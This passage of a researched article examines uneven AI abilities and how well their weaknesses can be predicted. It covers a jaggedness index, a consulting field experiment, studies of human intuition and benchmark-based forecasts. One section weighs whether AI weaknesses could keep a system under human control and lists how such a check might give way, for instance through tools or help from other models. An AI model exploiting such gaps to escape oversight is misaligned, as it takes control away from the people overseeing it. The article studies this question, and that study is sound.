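# Uneven AI abilities and whether AI weaknesses can be predicted

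## What a jagged profile is, and what it takes to predict a weakness

In artificial intelligence, jaggedness is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that differs markedly from the human pattern. The word applies mostly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. These models do some tasks far better than people and others worse, including some that people find easier.

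Two examples from November 2026 show how uneven AI abilities can be. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked it out with Claude, the company's AI model, and written it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. People had already used AI to solve hundreds of other long-open problems since September. Earlier in November, Mollick (2026) described in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* how Claude Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's newest public model, built a website for a poetry course. The site was accurate but joyless, and the model then overcorrected by turning it into a children's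 game. It did not detect either fault. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raised the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Knowing that a model is uneven is not enough to predict where it will fail, or whether it will still fail there next year. Much of the writing on jaggedness does not separate these questions, partly because of how the term began.

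### From "jagged frontier" to "jagged intelligence"

The image of a jagged frontier comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven colleagues. They wrote that AI does some tasks easily but cannot do others that seem about equally difficult. O'Toole (2026) dates the later exchange in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, offered "jagged intelligence" as a new coinage. He used it to describe the "strange, unintuitive" fact that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems but get wrong whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Three minutes later Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy acknowledged that the phrase might have come from there.

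Surprise was part of the meaning of "jagged" from the start. Mollick recalls in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that the term was meant to describe successes and failures that poorly matched human intuitions of difficulty. Karpathy, quoted in The Indian Express, wrote that some things work extremely well while others fail catastrophically, and "it's not always obvious which is which". He contrasted this with people, whose abilities are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. People rely on that correlation in ordinary life. For example, an employer who sees that an applicant can do advanced statistics does not check whether the applicant can compare two decimals.

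Newer definitions of jaggedness tend to keep the unevenness but drop the surprise. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) defines it as a pattern of pronounced strengths and weaknesses, relative to humans, that varies by task. This is an improvement, since surprise depends on the observer. An engineer who knows how a model was trained may expect a failure that baffles a consultant. But it is still hard in practice to know where to trust a model. In April 2025 Mollick applied the label "Jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to the best models of the day, and wrote that it often took human expertise to work out where they could be trusted (quoted in Willison, 2025). By November 2026 Mollick thought the remaining gaps were no longer a matter of simple errors or hallucinations, which made them harder to describe.

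### The jaggedness index

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a group at Google DeepMind, proposes a numerical measure of how uneven a system's abilities are. The measure starts from a capability profile, which is the system's scores across a set of tasks or abilities, kept separate instead of averaged. Whoever builds the profile has to choose the set, which could be the ten or twenty broad abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, practical skills (one occupational database lists 232 work activities, another about 14,000 skills), or the ways customers use the models.

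Raw scores on different tests are not comparable, so the next step is to restate each one as a distance from human performance. For task $i$, let $x_i$ be the model's score, $\mu_i$ the average score of a human group and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation within that group. The z-score is

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

and it counts how many human standard deviations the model stands above or below the human average. The reference is a group because single people are uneven too. A model with the same peaks and dips as the group counts as smooth.

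Some models are so far above people on some task that one score would swamp the rest, and on a task no human can do at all the calculation breaks down. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the z-scores at a limit $C$, for instance 3: anything above 3 becomes 3, and anything below −3 becomes −3. The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of the clipped scores $z'_i$ over the $N$ tasks in the profile:

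$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z'_i - \bar z')^2}$$

where $\bar z'$ is their mean. $J$ runs from 0 to $C$. A value of 0 means that the model is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on everything.

The worked example uses two generations of Google's Gemini model and two tests: AIME 2025, a fifteen-question mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples.

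| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z | Gemini 3 Pro | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |
| Average z | | | | 0.49 | | 1.38 |
| J | | | | 1.50 | | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.96 points above the human average in mathematics, and dividing by 3.5 gives a z-score of 1.99. On the visual reasoning puzzles it scored 23.2 percentage points below the human average, a z-score of −1.02. With only two tasks, the standard deviation is half the distance between the z-scores, which is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (half of 3.01) and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro (half of 1.82). The newer model was better on average, and its profile was less jagged because its visual reasoning had improved more than its mathematics.

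Morris and colleagues present these figures to illustrate the method, and the figures are too limited to support further conclusions. They cover only two tasks, so they show one gap but don't show whether the model has a third ability far below both. Morris and colleagues also warn that using too few categories can hide important spikes and dips.

$J$ also depends on the choice of baseline and tests. The mathematics baseline is a group of experts, students good enough to sit the competition. Measured against ordinary adults, both models would presumably hit the limit of 3 in mathematics, and $J$ would be about 2.0 and 1.3. The tests also have a ceiling. A model with perfect marks on both would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and a $J$ of 0.47, so it would count as somewhat jagged despite making no mistakes. Some of the drop in $J$ between the two Geminis comes from this ceiling, since Gemini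 2.5 Pro had fewer than two mathematics questions left to gain. Coey believes the opposite trend holds, with the gap between AI's best and worst performance growing, but offers no measurements, and a two-task example can't settle the question.

### Why an uneven model need not be a predictable one

Even with a hundred well-chosen tasks, $J$ would not show which tasks a model is weak on, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. $J$ is a standard deviation, so it stays the same when scores are swapped between tasks. The following example uses two invented families of models, A and B, each with three generations scored on four tasks. The entries are z-scores.

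| Task | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Programming | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Visual puzzles | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Planning | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Average | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| J | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The families start out identical, and in every generation they have the same average and the same $J$. Someone who studied the first generation and predicted that visual puzzles and planning would remain the weak spots would be right every time for family A. For family B, they would be right about one of the two tasks in the second generation and neither in the third. If the low points fall at random, knowing the old ones doesn't help predict the new ones, and a guess at which two of the four tasks will come out lowest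 has a one-in-six chance of being right. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a single number loses detail and want people to keep the whole profile alongside it, but even the whole profile describes only a generation that has already been tested.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a more formal, economic version of the point. It represents all possible tasks as a line, with scattered points where the AI knows the right answer. The AI interpolates between these points. Its expected error is zero at the points and largest midway between them, and it grows with the length of the gap. Users cannot see where the points are. Gans treats this lack of knowledge separately from the unevenness, and most of the results depend on it.

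In the paper's toy example, a bridge alternates between spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, and the long spans sag. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Anyone who needs the average underfoot to be below 6 metres should stay off, although the bridge looks safe by the plain average. A walker who can see the pylons can instead use the short spans and go round the long ones. Doubling the number of pylons shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres and makes the whole bridge safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. In Gans's terms, scaling raises reliability but leaves the shape of the unevenness unchanged.

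This is a model, not evidence about any real system, and it assumes that the new pylons go in evenly. AI companies instead look for the long spans. Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, for the one lagging part that holds back everything else and so draws the engineers' effort. He argues in One Useful Thing that mathematics was such a part, and that it improved rapidly once it had become an obvious barrier. If companies pick their targets this way, a well-known weakness may be among the least likely to last.

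### Three kinds of prediction

Predicting where a model will fail involves several questions, and a method can do well on one and badly on the others.

A class-level prediction is a forecast that a model will do worse on a specified kind of task, for instance worse on visual puzzles than on exam mathematics. An instance-level prediction is a forecast of whether the model will get one particular question right. A persistence prediction is a forecast that a weakness will remain in later systems, or until a given date.

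Suppose a model answers 95% of questions of one kind correctly and 70% of another. A forecast that it is weaker on the second kind is right, and helps a manager decide which work to hand over. But for any single question of the second kind, the best prediction is still that the model will get it right, and someone who always predicts this will miss every failure. A specific failure can also be easier to predict than the class of task it belongs to. Once Karpathy had posted the example of 9.11 and 9.9, anyone could forecast that the same model would probably get that question wrong again. It was far less clear whether the weakness covered decimals, comparisons of any kind, numbers that look like dates, or something else.

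Whether a weakness will last is a further question. In July 2024 Mollick advised people to keep an "impossibility list" of things that AI definitely could not do but could almost do, and to try them again whenever a new model came out. His example, in the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, was writing a satisfying puzzle or mystery. Each entry is a dated forecast that anyone can check. The list is not a fair sample of weaknesses, because AI will succeed at near misses sooner than at things it cannot begin to do.

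Opinion is divided on how long the unevenness will last. In an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner describes people who expect it to fade. Some foresee AI "remote workers" that can do everything a human remote worker can. Others think that once AI can automate AI research, it will fix whatever it is still bad at. Toner suspects that important weaknesses may continue for some time, even if AI overtakes people at most things in the long run. She cares more about the order in which abilities arrive, and the gaps between them, than about the end point. A little over a year later, Mollick wondered "a bit anxiously" how long the phase of Jagged AGI would last (quoted in Downes, 2026, a commentary also titled *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*).

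Some of this disagreement is about what counts as lasting. A widely shared drawing by the writer Tomas Pueyo shows AI ability growing so fast that even its weakest areas end up beyond the human range. Family A in the invented table partly fits this pattern. Visual puzzles and planning are still its lowest scores in the third generation, but they have reached the human average. They are therefore still weaknesses relative to the model's other abilities, but no longer relative to the average person. Anyone predicting that a weakness will last has to specify which comparison they mean.

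### What would remove the weakness?

Morris and colleagues describe jaggedness near the start of their paper as "a structural property of current architectures and scaling paradigms". Towards the end they concede that uneven profiles may be an artifact of the current moment, because a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked. These statements can both be true if unevenness in general is built into the way companies now make these systems but each particular weakness is temporary, as in family B. Evidence for the general claim, such as the 2013 work they cite on the intrinsic blind spots of neural networks, therefore does little to show that any one weakness will last.

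For a particular weakness, it is more useful to ask what change would remove it. Developers can change four things. The architecture is the basic design of the network, including how it splits up its input, how much it can take into account at once, and whether it can keep learning after release. The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as the probability a language model gives to the actual next word of a text. The data and rewards are the texts and practice tasks used in training and the scores given for good answers. The harness is the software around the finished model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes or history, and carries out its actions.

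A structural weakness is one that needs a change of architecture or training objective to remove, and that more data, more training of the same kind or a better harness will not remove. A training artifact is a weakness that disappears when the training data, tasks or rewards change and the basic design stays the same. A gap that closes with a better harness alone is not structural either, although the bare model may be no better than before. (Morris and colleagues likewise separate the jaggedness of a model from that of the whole system, with its tools and interface.)

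It can be hard to tell whether a real weakness is structural, as memory shows. Language models do not permanently learn new tasks from their work, which One Useful Thing counts among the major sources of jaggedness. This weakness is structural if the network itself must keep changing while in use, but not if a harness that keeps good notes is enough. The failures are the same in both cases, so looking at them cannot settle the question.

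It is also easier to prove that a weakness is a training artifact than that it is structural. One retraining on new data that removes the weakness proves it was an artifact. No single experiment proves that a weakness is structural, because other data might still fix it, so the case has to rest on repeated failures to fix it or on an argument from the model's design. Even when a new architecture removes a weakness, the weakness may not have been structural, since more data might have removed it too. Commercial releases make the cause harder to identify because they change several things at once.

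### Relying on what a system does badly

Whether AI weaknesses can be predicted matters for safety as well as for practical use, because some safety arguments rely on those weaknesses. Morris and colleagues argue that a highly jagged system may be a specialist without the breadth to carry out complex plans across many domains by itself. It would still need people to fill its gaps, and would arguably pose less risk of escaping human control than a smooth system. Extending this argument to a system that is superhuman at most things suggests that people could keep it in check through the few things it does badly.

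The same authors see a danger in the other direction, in systems with superhuman skill in a narrow field and too little common sense to use it safely. Coey's example is a model that is good at explaining bioweapons and bad at judging the intentions of whoever is asking. So it matters a great deal which weakness one has in mind. To serve as a check, it would have to meet at least these conditions:

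- It is real under good elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of. A low score may only mean that the testers wrote poor prompts. Fable 5.2 fixed its poetry site within minutes of being told what was wrong, and Mollick was unsure whether to blame the model or the instructions.
- It covers a whole class of tasks. A system that fails on one known question, or on one wording of it, can reach the same end by another route.
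- It lasts, in comparison with people and not only with the system's other abilities. Coey points out that when the worst skill of a very jagged system reaches human level, its average and best skills will already be far beyond it. A check of this kind would therefore give way at a bad moment, and Mollick expects little warning when such bottlenecks break.
- Tools cannot get round it, and neither can help from another model or a hired person. Mollick describes a team that used the model GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive surveys of medical evidence, in two days instead of roughly twelve work-years. The process still needed a person, because the AI could not open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. A harness with file access and a mailbox would take care of both.

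## The consulting experiment: can people tell where a model will fail?

People need to know where a weakness is before they can rely on it or work around it. The field experiment that introduced the jagged frontier shows what happened to skilled professionals who did not know. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of its consulting staff, in May and June 2023. They circulated a working paper that September, and *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026. Each consultant set aside five hours and had reason to try hard, since full participation counted towards their annual bonus and BCG gave special recognition to the top 20%.

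The researchers gave 385 of the consultants work that they expected AI to do well. These consultants had 90 minutes to complete 18 steps in developing a shoe for a neglected market, including proposing ten initial ideas and writing marketing slogans, a press release and the outline of a business article. The other 373 had up to an hour for a case about a retailer called Kleding. They read interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of finances for its three brands, then advised the chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue, a question with one right answer. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best model), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

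According to the Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a Harvard retrospective on the study, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps in the shoe task and worked about 25% faster than those without it, and graders rated their work about 32% higher in quality. (The 2023 working paper reported a 40% gain in quality.) On the Kleding case, consultants with GPT-4 did worse. The right brand was recommended by 84.5% of consultants without AI, 70.6% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting.

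A little training did not help and may have hurt. If each of the three groups had about 124 people, the gap between the two GPT-4 groups is slightly under two standard errors and could be due to chance. The gap between either of them and the group without AI is less likely to be due to chance.

These figures measure what consultants did with GPT-4's answers, not what they expected of it beforehand. Someone may know that a model makes mistakes and still not check its answers. Mollick's explanation in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* (2023) is that the consultants "fell asleep at the wheel". The phrase comes from an earlier experiment in which Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than recruiters with poorer AI or none. Consultants with GPT-4 also wrote better notes to the chief executive, even though more of their recommendations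 were wrong. Busy readers judge whether an analysis is sound partly by how well it is written, which would have misled them here.

### How the designers found a task that GPT-4 would fail

BCG chose the Kleding case so that GPT-4 would reach a convincing wrong answer. According to the working paper, as Mollick quotes it, AI was so capable that it was "difficult to design a task in this experiment outside the AI's frontier" on which skilled people would reliably do better. The designers used what Mollick calls the AI's blind spots. The right answer depended on combining the numbers in the spreadsheet with a crucial point in the interviews. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed that point.

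People could therefore find a weakness in GPT-4 in advance, but the designers had advantages that the consultants lacked. The designers knew the right answer, were looking for a failure, and could presumably discard any draft that GPT-4 solved. The consultants had one case and a plausible answer, with no answer key to check it against.

The experiment does not show how far the weakness extended, because one case cannot establish that GPT-4 would do badly on a whole class of tasks, such as those that require reconciling figures with interviews. Graders also marked the brand recommendation as right or wrong but rated the shoe ideas on quality, so GPT-4 might have made errors of judgment on the shoe task that the ratings did not pick up.

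The experiment also doesn't show how long the weakness lasted. The Harvard retrospective repeats the 2023 results and gives none for newer models, so we don't know when or why models became able to solve the Kleding case, if they have. It would be surprising if the best models of late 2026 still failed it, but a rerun would be hard to interpret because the task and accounts of its trick have been public for years and may be in the training data. A fair test would need new cases of the same kind.

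### How people generalise from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured expectations directly. They started from the observation that users decide what to give a model, so its performance in practice depends on their beliefs about it. Let $t(x)$ be 1 if model $f$ answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if not, and let $h(x|f)$ be the share of its use that people devote to that question. Its performance in practice is then

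$$\sum_x h(x|f)\,t(x).$$

A more capable model can score worse on this measure. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user soon learns to give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The user then sees the second model solve multivariable calculus problems, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. The second model gets a third of them wrong.

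Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people draw such inferences. Respondents first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalisation function" for the rule that leads from the observed answer to the new estimate. They collected 18,972 examples. The questions came from two standard test collections and covered 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

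Most random pairs of questions did not change people's beliefs, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would. On 492 new pairs, BERT predicted whether people would change their minds with an AUC of 0.81. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair that changed beliefs ranks above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions based only on whether the observed answer was right scored 0.60. People's inferences therefore follow a pattern: they carry over from chemistry to metabolism but not from television sitcoms to arithmetic, and a wrong answer changes beliefs more than a right one.

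The pattern does not fit the models well. In one example, Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly tracked which positions three people played after a series of swaps in a football match. People who saw this became more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that one wrong. In another example, the model worked out an economic quantity and then failed at basic arithmetic.

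Vafa and colleagues scored this fit for eight models, using BERT to stand in for the human respondents. If $b$ is the belief that an answer will be right, the score is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\,t\,b+\alpha(1-t)(1-b)\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,t+\alpha(1-t)\,]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the model's wrong answers. A user who hands over a question only when at least 50% sure of a right answer corresponds to $\alpha=1$, and one who insists on 99% corresponds to $\alpha=99$. Four of the eight models scored as follows:

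| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best when mistakes counted little and worst when they counted most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. But the scores in the last column are close. At $\alpha=99$, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about questions that the model gets wrong, so 0.379 means that people would give GPT-4's wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. For Alpaca, a far weaker model, the figure is only one or two percentage points lower. A gap that small, from 500 sampled pairs and simulated respondents, is weak evidence that better models mislead people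 more.

The low level of all the scores is more informative. Someone who answered "50%" to every question would score exactly 0.5 in every column. Once mistakes carried a heavy penalty, the simulated respondents did worse than that for every model, because they were too confident about the answers that turned out wrong.

### Are easy questions safe?

A user who has seen no earlier answers can still decide by difficulty, trusting the model with questions that look easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this rule on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, including two versions of GPT-4. They used five sets of questions: additions, anagrams, questions about the location and size of cities, science questions, and practical text transformations such as rearranging an agenda. The models received each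 question in 15 natural wordings and produced about 4.2 million answers in total.

In a survey, mostly of non-experts, people judged how hard such questions were. Zhou and colleagues used the results to score each question from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of average people expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" into a word scored 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, and one graduate-level chemistry question scored almost 100.

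Human judgment was a useful guide on average. The harder a question seemed to people, the less often the models got it right, and the correlation was high nearly everywhere. But almost no range of questions was easy enough for the models to answer without errors. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty level of any of the five sets. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones.

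These two findings are compatible, because how hard people find a class of questions can help predict how well a model will do on that class, but can't safely predict whether it will get a particular question right. A user could trust a model with any particular easy question only if the model succeeded at everything up to some level of difficulty.

The rule also fails at the other end of the scale. Newer models in the study declined fewer questions beyond their ability and gave plausible but wrong answers more often, so users got less warning. Zhou and colleagues ran a second survey to see whether people could catch such errors by checking the output. People accepted wrong answers too often on almost everything except easy additions and anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, which are simple to check.

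The result should not be overstated, because GPT-4 was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty, so one safe range did exist. Questions that seem easy can also be hard for people. One about the largest city near Toronto had a difficulty of nearly 92, so failures on the geography set are often on questions most people could not answer either. The study also left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, which now dominate.

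Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later published dozens of examples of the same problems in newer systems, including OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. These hand-picked examples show that such errors still occurred in 2024, but not how often, and they are weak evidence about models in 2026.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers caused the mismatch by adding ever harder material to the training data and by penalising answers that hedge. If they are right, rewarding models for reliability on easy questions would reduce it. They proposed this remedy but did not test it.

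### Does practice help?

People misjudge models partly because they expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, as a person's tend to. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants kept this expectation even after seeing evidence against it, and they never formed a full picture of an AI agent's separate strengths and weaknesses. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a similar error when people predicted an AI's choices rather than whether its answers would be right. People assumed that an AI would choose as they would, about as much as they assumed this of other people, but their predictions of other people were substantially more accurate.

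It is less clear how well experience corrects such misperceptions. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that feedback cannot fully remove them, because an AI system's true ability is hard to learn from use. The direct evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks. The review *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found ten studies that told participants how well they were doing. Nearly all of them involved classification or prediction, such as screening baggage X-rays or sorting recyclables, and only one involved making something (translating computer code). Consultants who write strategy notes get slower and vaguer feedback than the participants in these studies did.

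Telling people where an AI fails seems to work better than leaving them to find out. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants labelled 30 items with an AI's help, and some also read short descriptions of its typical errors. The descriptions improved results for reviews and bird pictures, but not for satellite images. Participants also kept improving with the reviews and bird pictures. With satellite images, those who had the descriptions started well ahead of people working without AI but finished about level with them.

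People's forecasts remain poor even for simple tasks, years after chatbots became common. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) tested 24 tasks that take less than five minutes, such as naming five Olympic medallists. One group predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take with and without AI, and another group did them. The first group overestimated how much AI would help. This mistake concerns saved effort rather than correctness, but it affects the same decision about what to hand over to AI.

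### What poor intuition does not show

AI failures may still be predictable. Users' intuition is a weak way to forecast them because it usually rests on a few remembered answers and an analogy with people. The designers of the Kleding case, who knew the model and could test it, did better. So did the specialists in *SciPredict* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict the outcomes of scientific experiments. The specialists rated how difficult and how feasible each prediction was, and models were more accurate on the questions rated easier and more feasible. The models' own confidence ratings did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

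Asking the model may still be useful for other kinds of work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models predict whether they would succeed at a task. All of the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks.

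Instead of relying on intuition, people can also predict failures by fitting a statistical model to records of what an AI system got right and wrong. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes an algorithm that finds the kinds of cases where the AI is strong or weak and describes them in plain language for users to study. This method needs a set of earlier questions with known answers, which the consultants did not have.

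## Benchmark profiles: predicting failures from test scores

Anyone with a record of a model's right and wrong answers can use it to forecast whether the model will answer new questions correctly. The simplest forecast uses the model's average score as its chance of getting each question right. A better forecast requires describing questions in terms that apply across tests.

Lexin Zhou, who led the 2024 study of easy questions, later worked on such a description with a larger group. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents their method, ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. ADeLe rates what each question demands, measures what each model can do on the same scales, and predicts which questions the model will get right. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

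### Rating what a question demands

There are 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or more". A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess. It is 75 for a question with four options, because a random guess is wrong 75% of the time.

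A classic psychological test shows how the scales differ. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the person taking the test has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the test might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It followed written instructions with three examples for each level. Its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the questions, including OpenAI's o1, Meta's Llama models and several small reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

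Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on one scale using only the questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. They plot the model's success rate on these questions against the demand level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should get about half the questions at that level right and more of the easier ones.

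Unlike an average score, this number does not depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Llama got 62% of the natural science questions right. If the test repeated the hardest ones 500 times, Llama's score would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

The 18 abilities form a capability profile. In these profiles, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were clearly better at logic and mathematics. They were also better at picking out relevant information and at modelling other minds, although only about 300 questions tested that last ability.

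### One question, worked through

Here is an invented question: "Ana puts the keys in the blue drawer, and Ben sees her do it and leaves. Carla moves the keys to the red drawer. Ana watches her, but Carla doesn't notice. Where does Carla think Ana will look?" Suppose the question rates 4 for modelling other minds, 2 for logical reasoning and 1 for everyday knowledge, and an invented model has abilities of 2, 5 and 5 on these scales.

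In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues give a simple formula for combining such numbers. For each scale $i$, it turns the gap between the ability $a_i$ and the demand $d_i$ into a chance of success:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i-d_i)}}$$

The gaps here are −2, 3 and 4, which give chances of 12%, 95% and 98%. One version of the formula then takes the geometric mean. Leaving out guessing and the other 15 scales, the forecast is

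$$(0.12 \times 0.95 \times 0.98)^{1/3} \approx 0.48$$

If the question were only about where the keys are now, the demand on modelling other minds might fall to 1. The chance on that scale would then be 73% and the forecast 88%. The method therefore provides a reason for the forecast as well as a number. This model is likely to have trouble with the original question because that question is about what one person thinks another person knows.

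The example also shows that the formula wrongly lets strengths make up for a weakness. Everyday knowledge doesn't help a model that loses track of who knows what, so its real chance of success, lucky guesses aside, is probably closer to 12% than to 48%. Using all 18 scales makes this worse. If each of the other 15 gave a 97% chance, the forecast would rise to 86%, almost hiding the weakness.

Zhou and colleagues' main forecasts avoid this problem. For each model, they trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined. It uses a question's 19 ratings to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. A forest can learn from the model's past answers that the model usually fails when the demand for modelling other minds is rated 4 or more, whatever the other ratings are. It does not use the ability scores, which serve mainly to explain the results.

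### How accurate are the forecasts?

Zhou and colleagues tested the forests under three conditions. For familiar tasks, the training data included other questions from the same task. For new tasks, they withheld whole tasks from training, and for new benchmarks they withheld whole benchmarks. The table gives the AUC for ranking questions the model gets right above those it gets wrong. A forecast based only on the average score would get 0.5, the same as guessing.

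| Forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings, average over 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the question text, average | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Demand ratings, GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Demand ratings, OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The averages give more weight to more accurate models. A language model that had learned to predict success from the wording of the questions did as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks but worse on new ones, so demand ratings seem to carry over better than wording does.

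These predictions about individual questions are useful, and much better than the guesses people made in the studies of intuition. But much of this accuracy does not require a detailed profile. When GPT-4o rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, that single rating gave an AUC of 0.73 on familiar tasks. Three ratings that do not measure any mental ability or knowledge (how unusual, how long and how guessable the question is) gave 0.74. The other 16 ratings alone gave 0.83, so the two sets of ratings must overlap a good deal. Knowing what kind of difficulty a question poses raises the AUC by about 0.1 over knowing only how difficult it is.

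Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions behind the study, reports prediction accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models like GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88, which was measured on familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions. The difference between AUC and accuracy matters because high accuracy can be easy to achieve. For example, o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success for it would be 84% accurate.

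Forecasts for reasoning models also lost the most accuracy on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that the test set contains too few very hard questions, since the best models often succeeded even at level 5. A forest needs enough examples of failure to learn to predict it. This problem will be worse for the models of late 2026, which are far stronger than o1. Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder questions and extending the scales to 10. The questions are also text only, so the profiles don't measure ability with images or navigation.

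### Scores on different tests move together

Judging by benchmark scores, models seem to differ mostly in how good they are overall. A profile with 18 abilities is useful only if they also differ in other ways.

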